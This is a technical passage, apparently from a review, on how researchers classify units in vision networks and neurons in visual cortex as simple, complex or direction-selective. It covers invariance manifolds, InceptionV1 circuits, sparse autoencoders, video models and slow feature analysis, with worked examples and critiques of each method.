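Twenty images are only samples of the images that drive a neuron, and blending them does not fill the gaps. Averaging two patches of stripes with opposite phases, for example, gives a uniform grey, which does not drive a complex cell. *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains a small network to generate the whole continuous set of effective images, called an invariance manifold. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and an extra number z, and outputs that pixel's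 brightness. Training rewards images that drive the neuron strongly, and makes images look alike when their z values are close and different when they are far apart.

For a model complex cell, moving z through its range took the stripes through a full cycle of phase. For a model simple cell, the network learned to ignore the extra inputs and produced the same image every time. But the settings can hide an invariance. When z ran along a line with two ends instead of round a circle, the network covered only half of the phase cycle. With a model neuron that tolerated changes in both phase and orientation, one value of the temperature, a parameter of the training objective, revealed both tolerances, while another revealed only the tolerance to phase. A run that finds no invariance should be repeated with other settings before the unit is classed as simple.

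Baroni and colleagues also recovered phase invariance in fitted models of macaque V1 neurons. They had already used another index to select these neurons as complex, so the result confirms that the method works on noisy biological data but is not independent evidence of a class.

### Aligning invariances to group neurons

Sorting neurons by invariance requires comparing them regardless of their receptive field position and preferred orientation. *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps.

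1. Learn the invariance manifold of each neuron with a drawing network like the one just described.
2. For every ordered pair of neurons, take the images of neuron A and find the single shift, rotation, scaling and shear that makes the whole set drive neuron B as strongly as possible.
3. Enter B's average response in a table, with 0 for its response to a grey image and 1 for its response to its own preferred image. Group neurons whose rows in the table are similar.

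The table's asymmetry is informative. An ideal simple cell, modelled as a rectified filter, can prefer the same stripes as an ideal complex cell.

| Source of the images | Response of the simple cell | Response of the complex cell |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | 1 | 1 |
| Complex cell | 0.32 | 1 |

The complex cell responds to the simple cell's one pattern as well as to others. The complex cell's images cover all phases, and a rectified filter's response averages 0.32 of its maximum over a full cycle. Shifting the images cannot raise this average, because a shift moves every image by the same amount, so they still cover all phases.

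The procedure recovered all six types of neuron in a test on 36 simulated neurons. Bashiri and colleagues then applied it to fitted models of 100 macaque V1 neurons, the best predicted of 458, and obtained five clusters. The two largest contained simple and complex cells. Neurons in the smaller clusters preferred more complicated patterns. One cluster responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes in them. All five clusters included neurons from both animals. When the researchers showed the images to a second fitted model with a different architecture, its model neurons responded at 89 per cent of the level evoked by images generated using that second model, so the invariances are unlikely to be specific to one network.

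The number five is less secure. Bashiri and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which divides any set of neurons into groups, even a smooth continuum, and they chose where to stop dividing by inspecting the images. They also could not rule out that some clusters came from recording artefacts, such as errors in assigning spikes to neurons. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes an analysis that separated the known cell types of the retina into distinct clusters but arranged mouse V1 neurons in a smooth continuum. Network channels could be checked in a comparable way by running the alignment on simulated units whose invariance varies gradually and seeing whether the resulting clusters look less distinct than those from the real channels.

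## Tracing a unit's invariance to its weights

A unit's responses show that it is invariant, but not how it becomes invariant. In a network, a researcher can look for the cause directly, because they can read every weight that feeds the unit. Calling a unit complex then implies that its tolerance to phase comes from inputs with different phases, and that the tolerance should disappear when the researcher removes those inputs.

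In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They traced what they call circuits, small sets of units and the weights that connect them. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the units at both ends respond to, so the work starts at the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, and moves up.

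### Complex Gabor units in the second layer

Most of the 64 channels in InceptionV1's first layer are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. In the second layer, the group found units they called complex Gabors, which respond to edges of a particular orientation but are fairly insensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is bright. Each complex Gabor has positive weights from several first-layer filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign.

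Each unit in the second layer, a 1 × 1 convolution, has one weight per input channel and takes its input from a single position. It can't pool over positions, so it pools over channels. This seems to reverse the common analogy, since the complex units here are in a convolution layer. However, the 3 × 3 max pooling with a stride of 2 between the two layers also adds some invariance.

Neighbouring first-layer units lie two pixels apart, so the pooling window covers three positions spread over four pixels. The calculated values below assume vertical stripes and ideal filters without biases, and they leave out a normalization step that follows the pooling. The last column is for a second-layer unit that adds an opposite-sign pair with equal weights.

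| Stripe period | F1/F0, one filter | Minimum ÷ maximum, pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any, without pooling | 1.57 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| 8 pixels | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 12 pixels | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 16 pixels | 1.01 | 0.65 |

Pooling alone makes a single filter complex by the F1/F0 measure for 4-, 8- and 12-pixel stripes, although its response still falls to zero somewhere in the cycle. Without pooling, the response of the opposite-sign pair drops to zero twice per cycle. Adding pooling keeps the pair's response at half its maximum or more, except with four-pixel stripes, where neighbouring positions are half a cycle apart and pooling only duplicates the opposite-sign filter. A complex Gabor that also draws on filters a quarter of a cycle apart would need pooling less. To separate the effect of pooling from that of combining filters in the real network, one can replace each pooled value with the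 value at the centre of its window and repeat the phase sweep.

### A taxonomy of 1,056 channels

Complex Gabors are one family in the group's taxonomy of all 1,056 channels in the first five layers. To sort them, the researchers looked at each channel's synthesized preferred images, the photographs that excited it, its inputs from the previous layer and its use in the next layer. They studied some channels long enough to fill whole articles and others for only a few minutes.

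They called the families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but regarded many others as categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. No fixed criterion separates complex Gabors from neighbouring families, such as Gabor-like units that are less selective for orientation, so a count of complex Gabors is not comparable to a count of units with F1/F0 below 1. Automatic labelling also has problems. One method matched a fifth-layer channel most closely to cats, but the channel seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

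### Combining separate cases

Complex Gabors are an early example of a pattern that Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases", in which a network detects several versions of something separately and then combines them. In their main example, a circuit for dog heads, one pathway detects heads facing left over three layers while another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Both pathways excite units in a later layer, which respond to heads facing either way.

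The network could have reached the same tolerance by ignoring the arrangement of eyes, snout and fur. A unit built that way would also respond to a scrambled head. Both kinds of unit would respond to a photograph and its mirror image, so that test can't distinguish them, but the mechanism can be identified from the weights. In the circuit the group found, the excitatory weights from the left-facing and right-facing detectors extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout falls in the same place in both cases.

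Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe a similar signature for rotation. Several units detect a boundary between green and purple, each at a different orientation. They feed a unit that responds to one colour surrounded by the other, and the pattern of weights from each boundary detector rotates with that detector's orientation. If a unit tolerates rotation because it combines rotated copies of a feature, its weights from those copies should be rotated versions of each other.

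The structure of the complex Gabor also appears in later layers. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) studies fifteen channels that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. A boundary detector in the next layer receives strong excitation both from channels tuned to fine texture on the left and from channels tuned to it on the right. It therefore responds whichever side has the fine texture, much as a complex Gabor responds whichever side is bright.

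Many of these later units receive input through a bottleneck, a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels before a larger filter. The group combined the two sets of weights by multiplying them, which ignores the ReLU between them. Predictions from the combined weights are therefore approximate, whereas the complex Gabors have no such intermediate step.

### Scale invariance in ResNet18

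Unlike InceptionV1, ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input to the output of its convolutions, channel by channel. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, proposes that this addition can produce invariance to size. The convolutions enlarge the receptive field, so a channel might represent a small version of a pattern in the block's input and a larger version in the convolutions' output, and the sum would respond to both.

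To find such channels, Longon synthesized one preferred image for the block's input and another for the convolutions' output. A channel had to meet two conditions.

1. Doubling the size of the input's preferred image raises the convolutions' response to it, with negative responses to the original size counted as zero.
2. The block's final output responds about equally to both preferred images, with a ratio between 2/3 and 3/2.

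Of seven blocks tested, four contained channels that passed.

| Block | Channels that passed | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 9.4 per cent |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 per cent |
| 2.1 | 23 | 18 per cent |
| 3.1 | 46 | 18 per cent |

Many of the images look convincing, especially in block 3.1, where some channels respond most to a small spotted texture or curve at the input and to a larger one after the convolutions. But the conditions are weak, because a channel can meet both without being invariant to size. Suppose that a channel's input responds with 10 to dots and 0 to car fronts, while its convolutions respond with −1 to dots and 10 to car fronts. The output is 9 for dots and 10 for car fronts, so the channel meets the second condition. If doubling the dots' size raises the convolutions' response from −1 to 0.1, it also meets the first. Adding each channel's input to the convolution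 result of a different, randomly chosen channel would show how often pairs meet the conditions by chance. The conditions also compare only two images, so a channel could meet them and still not respond at sizes in between.

Longon then ablated the channels that had passed in blocks 2.1 and 3.1, replacing their output at every position with its average over many photographs, and compared the effect with that of ablating ten random sets of other channels. Some channels matter more than others for recognition at any size, so Longon chose the random sets by how much damage their removal did on ordinary photographs. In block 2.1 it did more damage than removing the scale-invariant channels, and in block 3.1 it did at least nearly as much. When the photographs were enlarged by cropping away 10 to 50 per cent, removing the scale-invariant channels became more harmful relative to removing the random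 sets. The shift was small but appeared at all five crop sizes.

This connects the channels with recognition across sizes, but it doesn't test the proposed mechanism, because Longon removed the whole sum. A direct test would remove one part at a time. Removing the block's input should eliminate the channel's response to the small pattern but not to the large one, and removing the convolutions' result should do the reverse.

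### Invariant units and mixed units

The channel that responds to dots and car fronts shows a wider problem, which is that some units respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these units polysemantic. Another example, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The unit that responds to dog heads facing either way differs from these because its cases are views of the same thing.

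Invariant and mixed units both produce several different preferred images and have positive weights from several detectors, so neither a search for diverse preferred images nor the weights alone will settle which kind a unit is. How later layers use the unit is more informative. If they separate its cases again, the unit is mixed, whereas if they treat the cases alike, calling it invariant is more reasonable. Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car signal over units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs by reading several of these units at once, as long as the two seldom appear together.

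In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. Where this occurs, a single unit may be the wrong thing to classify. For example, a unit might combine a phase-invariant edge feature with a colour-contrast feature. Grey gratings drive only the edge feature, so the unit would be classified as complex by its F1/F0 ratio, which does not reflect the colour feature.

### What sparse autoencoders change

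A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It takes a layer's responses at one position, written as a list of numbers x, and approximates them as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of responses across channels, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the strengths so that only a few features are active at once. There are usually more features than channels.

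Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers covered by the taxonomy. Researchers had been unable to classify channel 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder separated it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabors. Classifying the layer channel by channel would therefore miss some of its complex Gabor features, because they contribute to a channel that doesn't look like a complex Gabor.

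Another channel, in the fifth layer, responds to curves in two very different orientations. It separated mainly into two ordinary curve features and a third that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton increased the penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This suggests that the third feature was left over from incomplete separation, but it also shows that the strength of the penalty affects how many orientations a feature covers. A penalty strong enough to separate unrelated features might also split a truly invariant one.

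Researchers also choose how many features an autoencoder has. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which a broad feature of a small autoencoder becomes several specific ones in a larger one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports an experiment with points on a circle, in which autoencoders slightly reduced their training error by covering the circle with more and narrower features. The share of complex features in a layer therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, whereas the layer's number of channels is fixed.

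A researcher can classify a feature much like a unit, by showing the gratings, passing the layer's responses through the autoencoder and computing F1, F0 and the minimum-to-maximum ratio from fᵢ. The autoencoder usually applies its own threshold, which can change the result. If a response varies between 0.7 and 1 and the autoencoder subtracts 0.6, the feature varies between 0.1 and 0.4, so the minimum-to-maximum ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.25.

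Training on part of a layer can also miss features. Gorton first used only one of the parallel branches in the fourth and fifth layers, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. In later autoencoders trained on the whole fifth layer, even the most concentrated feature had about 20 per cent of its positive weight outside that branch. The original features remain valid, but the method would have missed others that spread across branches.

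The same tools can trace circuits between features. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found features for left-facing and right-facing animals that both feed an animal-face feature in the next layer. This is the same pattern as the dog-head circuit, but between features instead of units. Bozoukov gives selected examples and does not estimate how common the pattern is.

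### Features that include their own transformations

An ordinary autoencoder learns each orientation of a curve as a separate feature, and the researcher has to work out which features belong together. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, builds the transformations into the training by using 32 versions of each photograph, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. The encoder receives only the layer's responses to the original, but the decoder has to predict the responses to all 32 versions. Each feature's decoder pattern therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version.

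Comparing the blocks shows what the feature is invariant to. A curve detector's blocks repeat only after a full turn, while a line detector's repeat after 180 degrees. A feature that is fully invariant to rotation would have identical blocks. Replacing the rotations with small shifts would give a similar test for phase invariance.

Gorton also compared pairs of features after rotating or flipping one to match the other as closely as possible, much as Bashiri and colleagues did with neurons. In a two-dimensional map of the resulting similarities, features formed clusters that largely matched the families in the hand-made taxonomy, and the clusters were more distinct than with an ordinary autoencoder. This supports the families, but such maps can exaggerate gaps, so the original similarities are better evidence for separate classes. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related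 design that learns a code unaffected by the transformation and, separately, how the transformation changes the layer's responses.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together. In InceptionV1, one block responded to curves at every orientation, while units and ordinary autoencoder features each cover only a narrow range. The position within the block encoded the curve's orientation. About 59 per cent of the variance followed a pattern that repeats once per full turn, and 18 per cent followed one that repeats twice. Fel and colleagues conclude that detectors that respond the same way after a half turn use the second pattern.

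They compare the block to the energy model, and the two are closely related. If the block's two coordinates vary with a grating's phase as the outputs of the model's two filters do, each coordinate depends on phase, but the block's length, the square root of the sum of their squares, does not. The same block is therefore simple if one measures a single coordinate and complex if one measures the length. A researcher can always calculate the length, but that is not evidence that any later unit does, so it is important to check which quantity the network itself uses.

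### Checking a label against the weights

For a unit labelled complex, the check can proceed as follows.

1. List the inputs that contribute most while the unit responds to its best gratings. The contribution is the weight times the input's response, since a large weight from a silent channel adds nothing.
2. Predict the phase curve. Measure each of these inputs over a full cycle, multiply by its weight, add the results and the bias, and apply the ReLU. Using every input from the layer before would reproduce the unit's response exactly and test nothing, so the prediction should use only the few inputs said to matter.
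3. Remove the inputs said to cause the invariance and repeat the sweep.
4. As a control, remove other inputs with a similar total contribution. The unit may respond less, but it should stay invariant.
5. Look at photographs that drive the unit strongly, moderately and weakly, in case it has a second function that gratings don't reveal.

A hypothetical unit illustrates steps 2 and 3. It has no bias and receives input from four rectified filters. The filters have the same stripes at phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the unit's weights on them are 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, respectively.

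| Change to the inputs | F1/F0 | Minimum ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Set 180° and 270° to zero | 1.12 | 0 |
| Set 90° and 270° to zero | 0.08 | 0 |
| Replace 180° and 270° with their means | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Removing the filters at 180 and 270 degrees turns the unit from complex to simple, as the opposite-sign explanation predicts. Removing those at 90 and 270 degrees also destroys the invariance, but F1/F0 hardly changes because the remaining two filters have opposite signs.

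The last row differs from the second only in the method of removal. Replacing the filters' responses with their averages over the cycle keeps F0 the same, so the ratio stays below 1 even though the phase-dependent part of both inputs is gone. Setting the inputs to zero may stop a unit with a negative bias from responding. It is best to try both methods and compare the phase curves.

Removing a unit can also show how it affects the network's output. *Zoom In* reports that deleting a detector for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as expected from the circuit.

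The most demanding test of a proposed mechanism is to rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, using the method of curve detection they had inferred from InceptionV1. Its units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did over a range of orientations and radii. Such a comparison needs fine steps in orientation and curvature, because Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that barely visible changes in either could alter a curve unit's response by several standard deviations. They saw similar fragility in the second layer's Gabor units, so a coarse phase sweep may miss sharp dips in a complex Gabor unit's response that its main weights would not predict.

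## Sorting units by their response to motion

The networks in the last section classify still images, so their weights connect units only across positions and channels. A video model can also have weights across time, so its units can be selective for the direction of motion, which units in an image model cannot be. Like complex cells in V1, some units in a video model can respond to a moving edge whichever way it travels, while others respond only to one direction.

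### Why one frame is not enough

A drifting grating is a sequence of phases. If it moves an eighth of a cycle per frame, a unit receives the phases 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees. Reversing the drift reverses their order. A feed-forward unit that processes one frame at a time gives each phase the same response as before, so its eight responses are the same numbers in reverse. Their mean, F0, does not change. F1 does not change either, because reversing the drift changes only the sign of the sine sum in its formula, and squaring removes the sign. A unit in an image network can therefore be sensitive to position, and can be simple or complex, but it cannot be direction-selective.

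Any direction preference measured in such a unit is an artifact of the test. One cause is a clip that does not contain a whole number of cycles. Suppose a rectified filter responds with sin φ when that is positive and with zero otherwise, and a grating starts at phase 0 and drifts for one and a half cycles. The filter responds during two half-cycles in one direction and only one in the other, so its mean response is twice as large in the first direction.

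Natural video causes a subtler error by making a unit that detects pose seem to detect motion. Dogs walking left usually face left, so a unit that detects left-facing dog heads, like the one in InceptionV1, will respond more to dogs moving left even though it has no information about movement. Playing the clip backwards corrects this error because the dog then moves right while still facing left.

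A unit needs several frames of input to be direction-selective, but having them does not guarantee it. A unit that adds a filter's outputs for two successive frames responds equally to both directions. The same is true of any linear filter whose weights are one spatial pattern multiplied by one time course, with or without a ReLU after it. A researcher can check for this in the first layer of a video network by arranging each filter's weights as a table with one row per frame. If every row is a multiple of the same pattern, the filter cannot be direction-selective.

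### Motion energy

Adelson and Bergen (1985) extended the energy model to motion by using filters that are oriented in space and time. When the brightness of a moving grating is plotted with position on one axis and time on the other, the stripes slope in a direction that depends on the direction of movement. A filter whose stripes slope the same way matches gratings moving in that direction but not the opposite one.

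Two frames are enough to show how this works. Let a and b be the outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart for the current frame, with a = cos φ and b = sin φ, and let a₀ and b₀ be their outputs for the previous frame. The motion energy is

E = (a − b₀)² + (b + a₀)²

If the phase increases by δ from one frame to the next, the terms containing φ cancel and E = 2 + 2 sin δ. If the phase decreases by δ, E = 2 − 2 sin δ. The unit is complex, because its response does not depend on φ, and it is direction-selective unless sin δ is zero.

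| Phase step per frame | E, phase increasing | E, phase decreasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 |
| 30° | 3 | 1 |
| 90° | 4 | 0 |
| 180° | 2 | 2 |
| 270° | 0 | 4 |

The first term in brackets, a − b₀, is a linear filter covering both frames. This filter alone, followed by a ReLU, makes a direction-selective simple unit. At a step of 90 degrees, its response to one direction is 2 cos φ when that value is positive and zero otherwise, and its response to the other direction is always zero. Phase sensitivity and direction selectivity are therefore separate properties, and a video model can contain units with all four combinations.

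In the last row of the table, the unit's preference reverses because a grating that moves three quarters of a cycle forwards between frames looks the same as one that moves a quarter of a cycle backwards. This can mislead tests of video models, so the test gratings should move less than half a cycle between the frames the model actually receives, which may be only every second or eighth frame of the clip.

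### Measuring direction and speed selectivity

Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, use a common direction index,

DI = 1 − Rₙ/Rₚ

where Rₚ is the response in the preferred direction and Rₙ the response in the opposite one. They multiply it by 100, but it is given here as a fraction. A unit that responds equally to both directions scores 0, and one that responds to a single direction scores 1. Other studies divide the difference between the two responses by their sum, which gives lower values. Responses of 10 and 5 score 0.5 on the first index and 0.33 on the second.

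Resting activity distorts this index as it does F1/F0. If a unit responds with 5 to a blank screen, 10 to the preferred direction and 6 to the opposite one, the index is 0.4, but subtracting the blank response first raises it to 0.8. If motion in the opposite direction suppresses the response below its resting level, the corrected index exceeds 1. Averaging a channel over all positions hides its sensitivity to phase but not its direction selectivity, because every unit in the channel prefers the same direction.

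The index also depends on the speed and stripe width of the gratings. Lindeberg (2025), in *Direction and speed selectivity properties for spatio-temporal receptive fields*, calculates how it should behave for idealized cells. His model of a simple cell is a smooth Gaussian bump, differentiated m times across its preferred orientation and moving at the cell's preferred speed. The first derivative has one light and one dark region, and each further derivative adds another. For a grating moving along the preferred axis, the relative response is

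R = (r² − 2r + 2)^(−m/2)

where r is the grating's speed divided by the preferred speed. The formula assumes that the field's width divided by its duration equals the preferred speed. Setting r to −1 gives the response to the preferred speed in the opposite direction, and the direction index follows from it.

| Order m | Stationary (r = 0) | Twice the preferred speed | Opposite direction | Direction index |
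|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

These values hold only if the experimenter finds the best stripe width separately for each speed and direction. If the stripe width is fixed at the best value for the preferred motion, the first-order cell's response to the opposite direction falls from 0.45 to 0.14, and its index rises from 0.55 to 0.86. Two studies that treat stripe width differently could therefore report quite different indices for the same unit.

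Lindeberg also shows mathematically that direction tuning sharpens with elongation, the length of the receptive field along its stripes divided by its width across them. By his formula, a first-order cell responds to a grating 30 degrees from its preferred direction at 86 per cent of its maximum if the elongation is 1, but at only 40 per cent if it is 4. Elongation does not affect speed tuning along the preferred axis, whereas a higher order sharpens both kinds of tuning. His models of complex cells, which add the squared outputs of two orders and pool them over a neighbourhood, follow the same pattern.

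Classifying video units could test these predictions. If long units had narrower speed tuning than short ones of the same order, the model would not describe them. The theory also predicts receptive fields at all speeds and elongations, so tuning widths should form a continuum, with no gap between sharply and broadly tuned units.

### Static, dynamic, joint and residual units

The deeper units of a video model may barely respond to gratings. Kowal, Siam and colleagues therefore used ordinary videos in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), changing either their content or their dynamics. They define static information as what a single frame can supply, such as colour and texture, and dynamic information as what requires several frames, which includes flicker as well as movement.

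1. Make dynamic pairs by rendering one clip in two of four artistic styles. The colours and textures differ, but the movement is the same.
2. Make static pairs from one clip in one style by shuffling the order of its frames.
3. Average each channel's response over the whole clip, which gives one number per video.
4. Correlate these numbers across all static pairs, and separately across all dynamic pairs.
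5. Call the channel static if only the static correlation is above 0.5, dynamic if only the dynamic correlation is, joint if both are, and residual if neither is.

A unit can qualify as "joint" without being sensitive to movement, although the name suggests that it combines content and movement. For example, if a unit processes one frame at a time, shuffling the frames leaves its average over the clip unchanged, so its static correlation is 1. If it detects a shape that the change of style preserves, its dynamic correlation will also be high, and it will qualify as joint. In a later paper, the group acknowledges that shape confounds the two factors, since a moving object's outline is visible both in its movement and in each frame.

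Kowal and colleagues tested action-recognition models trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of short clips of human actions. The models included three convolutional networks (C2D, I3D and X3D), two transformers (MViT and TimeSformer) and SlowFast, which has a slow branch that samples few frames and a fast branch that samples many. In the last layer before the classifier, the single-stream models contained mainly static and joint units, except for FastOnly, the fast branch trained alone. FastOnly had a substantial number of dynamic units, and the fast branch of the full SlowFast network had more. A layer of single-frame detectors would also contain only static and joint units, so the result gives no evidence that the other single-stream models detect motion. I3D had about the same dynamic score as C2D, whose filters each cover a single frame.

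A dynamic label is better evidence, because a unit gets it only if shuffling changes its response. But it does not show direction selectivity, since a unit that responds to flicker, or to fast movement in any direction, could also be dynamic. A third kind of pair, a clip and the same clip played backwards, would separate these units from direction-selective ones.

#### How far the threshold decides the class

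Three invented units illustrate what happens when the threshold rises.

| Static correlation | Dynamic correlation | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | joint | static | static |
| 0.55 | 0.85 | joint | dynamic | dynamic |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | dynamic | dynamic | residual |

Kowal and colleagues repeated their analysis at thresholds up to 0.8 and found that the proportions of unit types changed. In RTNet, a model that separates moving objects from their background, joint units were reclassified as static as the threshold rose. In FusionSeg, a model for the same task, static and dynamic units both became more common at first, but at 0.8 most units were residual. The ranking of models was more stable than the proportions. Among the action-recognition models, only FastOnly and SlowFast's fast branch produced specialized dynamic units at any threshold,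 and the fast branch still had many at 0.8. A comparison of training sets depended more on the threshold. FusionSeg's last fusion layer had more dynamic units after training on TAO-VOS than on DAVIS16 at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, but not at higher ones. Plotting the two correlations against each other for every channel avoids having to choose a threshold and shows whether gaps separate the groups.

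The group also published percentages for whole layers, which are easy to mistake for counts of units. They come from a formula without a threshold:

dynamic share = e^D / (e^D + e^S + e)

D and S are the average dynamic and static correlations, and the last term stands for pairs of identical videos, whose correlation is 1. A layer with D = 0 and S = 1 still has a dynamic share of 16 per cent, and neither the dynamic nor the static share can exceed 33 per cent when D and S are equal. Solving the formula for D and S recovers the averages. The percentages below come from *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study. SlowOnly is the slow branch trained alone. Diving48 contains 48 kinds of dive, and Something-Something-v2 (SSv2) shows people handling objects.

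| Model and training set | Dynamic share | Static share | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| SlowOnly, Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| SlowOnly, SSv2 | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly, Kinetics-400 | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly, Diving48 | 23.8% | 27.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| FastOnly, SSv2 | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

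Kowal and colleagues conclude that SSv2 is a better test of dynamics than Diving48 or Kinetics-400. The averages suggest that the SSv2 models stand out because shuffling the frames disturbs their responses more, which is not the reason the percentages imply. SlowOnly's dynamic correlation is almost the same for all three training sets, and FastOnly's is lower for SSv2 than for Kinetics-400. Some of the variation may come from the test videos, which also differed between the training sets. A separate experiment, in which the group trained the models on shuffled frames, supports the conclusion more directly, because accuracy fell much more on SSv2 than on the other two sets.

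The proportion of units in each class can change greatly while a model's performance barely changes. During training on SSv2, Kowal and colleagues repeatedly switched off channels with high static correlations. In a 50-layer network, this raised the share of dynamic units from 10.7 per cent to as much as 80 per cent, but accuracy stayed between 54.0 and 55.2 per cent. The method selects channels by the same correlation that later defines the classes, so some increase was to be expected. However, the trained models also became worse at classifying shuffled clips, which is independent evidence that they relied more on frame order.

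To test whether the labels matter for the output, the group removed units from a SlowFast network trained on SSv2. Removing 70 per cent of the dynamic units lowered accuracy by 5 per cent more than removing as many static ones. In MATNet, another segmentation model, removing the most static 40 per cent of units in one layer reduced performance to zero. The control for MATNet was weaker than a random sample, because the researchers drew it from the units least biased towards that layer's dominant factor.

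### Complex-like units learned from image sequences

Units can also learn from video to tolerate changes of phase. As an edge moves across a small patch of an image, a linear filter's output rises and falls quickly, but the edge stays in the patch for longer. A unit trained to respond as steadily as possible should therefore learn to ignore the edge's exact position.

Slow feature analysis is an algorithm based on this idea that searches a chosen set of functions for those whose output changes least from one moment to the next. Each output must have a fixed variance, which rules out constant outputs, and must be uncorrelated with the others. Berkes and Wiskott allowed all polynomials of degree 2, which can multiply pairs of pixels and so include both linear filters and the energy model. They made 250,000 frames by moving, rotating and zooming a 16 × 16 pixel window over 36 photographs, and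 gave each unit two successive frames as input.

The 100 slowest units all had F1/F0 ratios of 0.16 or less, and 98 of them combined phase invariance with a preferred image like a Gabor filter. Some were strongly direction-selective. The preferred image of one such unit had the same stripes in both frames with a phase shift between them, as in the motion energy model. The very slowest units preferred speeds near zero, and direction-selective units were more common among the faster ones.

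In control experiments, the units received one frame at a time. They could no longer be direction-selective, but they still learned phase invariance. A unit can therefore acquire this invariance from the order of its training images without comparing two frames. Shifts of the window were necessary and sufficient to produce Gabor-like preferred images. Replacing the photographs with noise of similar average statistics gave almost the same result, apart from two units with ratios of about 1.5, so the invariance depends more on the images' motion than on their content.

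Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, trained similar units on simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that spreads across the retina before an animal can see. In one simulation, 45 of the 50 slowest units had an F1/F0 ratio below 1. This count overstates how many units resemble the energy model. When the input to a polynomial of degree 2 is a grating, the squared terms produce only a constant and a part that varies twice per cycle, so F1 comes entirely from the linear terms. A unit that squares a single filter therefore has a ratio of 0, like the opposite-sign pair. When Dähne and colleagues examined the weights, they found matched pairs of Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart in only about half of the units. They warn readers not to expect their histogram to resemble the proportions of simple and complex cells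 in the cortex. The algorithm optimizes only for slow outputs, which does little to favor simple cells.

Training for slowness yields complex-like units, and so does training for sparseness, which rewards a layer for having few active units at a time. Some researchers had concluded that the two goals were equivalent. Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, compared two algorithms that differ only in this goal and found that the learned filters had substantially different shapes. Units that share the label "complex" can therefore combine different filters.

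Gregor and LeCun (2010) used both principles in *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network*. Their network represents a few successive frames with two sets of units. Invariant units must keep the same value for all the frames, while location units may change from frame to frame, and a penalty keeps both sets sparse. The network multiplies the signals from the two sets to reconstruct the image. For a moving vertical edge, an invariant unit would represent vertical edges at every position in its range, and a location unit would represent edges of every orientation at the current position. Multiplying their signals would leave only the vertical edge at that position.

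After training, the invariant units responded to edges over a much wider range of positions than the simple units that supplied their input, but over a similar range of orientations. Part of this tolerance was built in, because the invariant units receive the absolute values of the simple units' outputs. Although they learned from moving images, these units cannot be direction-selective, because the network applies the same weights to each frame and adds the results, so reversing the frames changes nothing. The network also uses different weights at neighbouring positions, so it is not convolutional, and a researcher would have to classify its units one by one rather than by channel.

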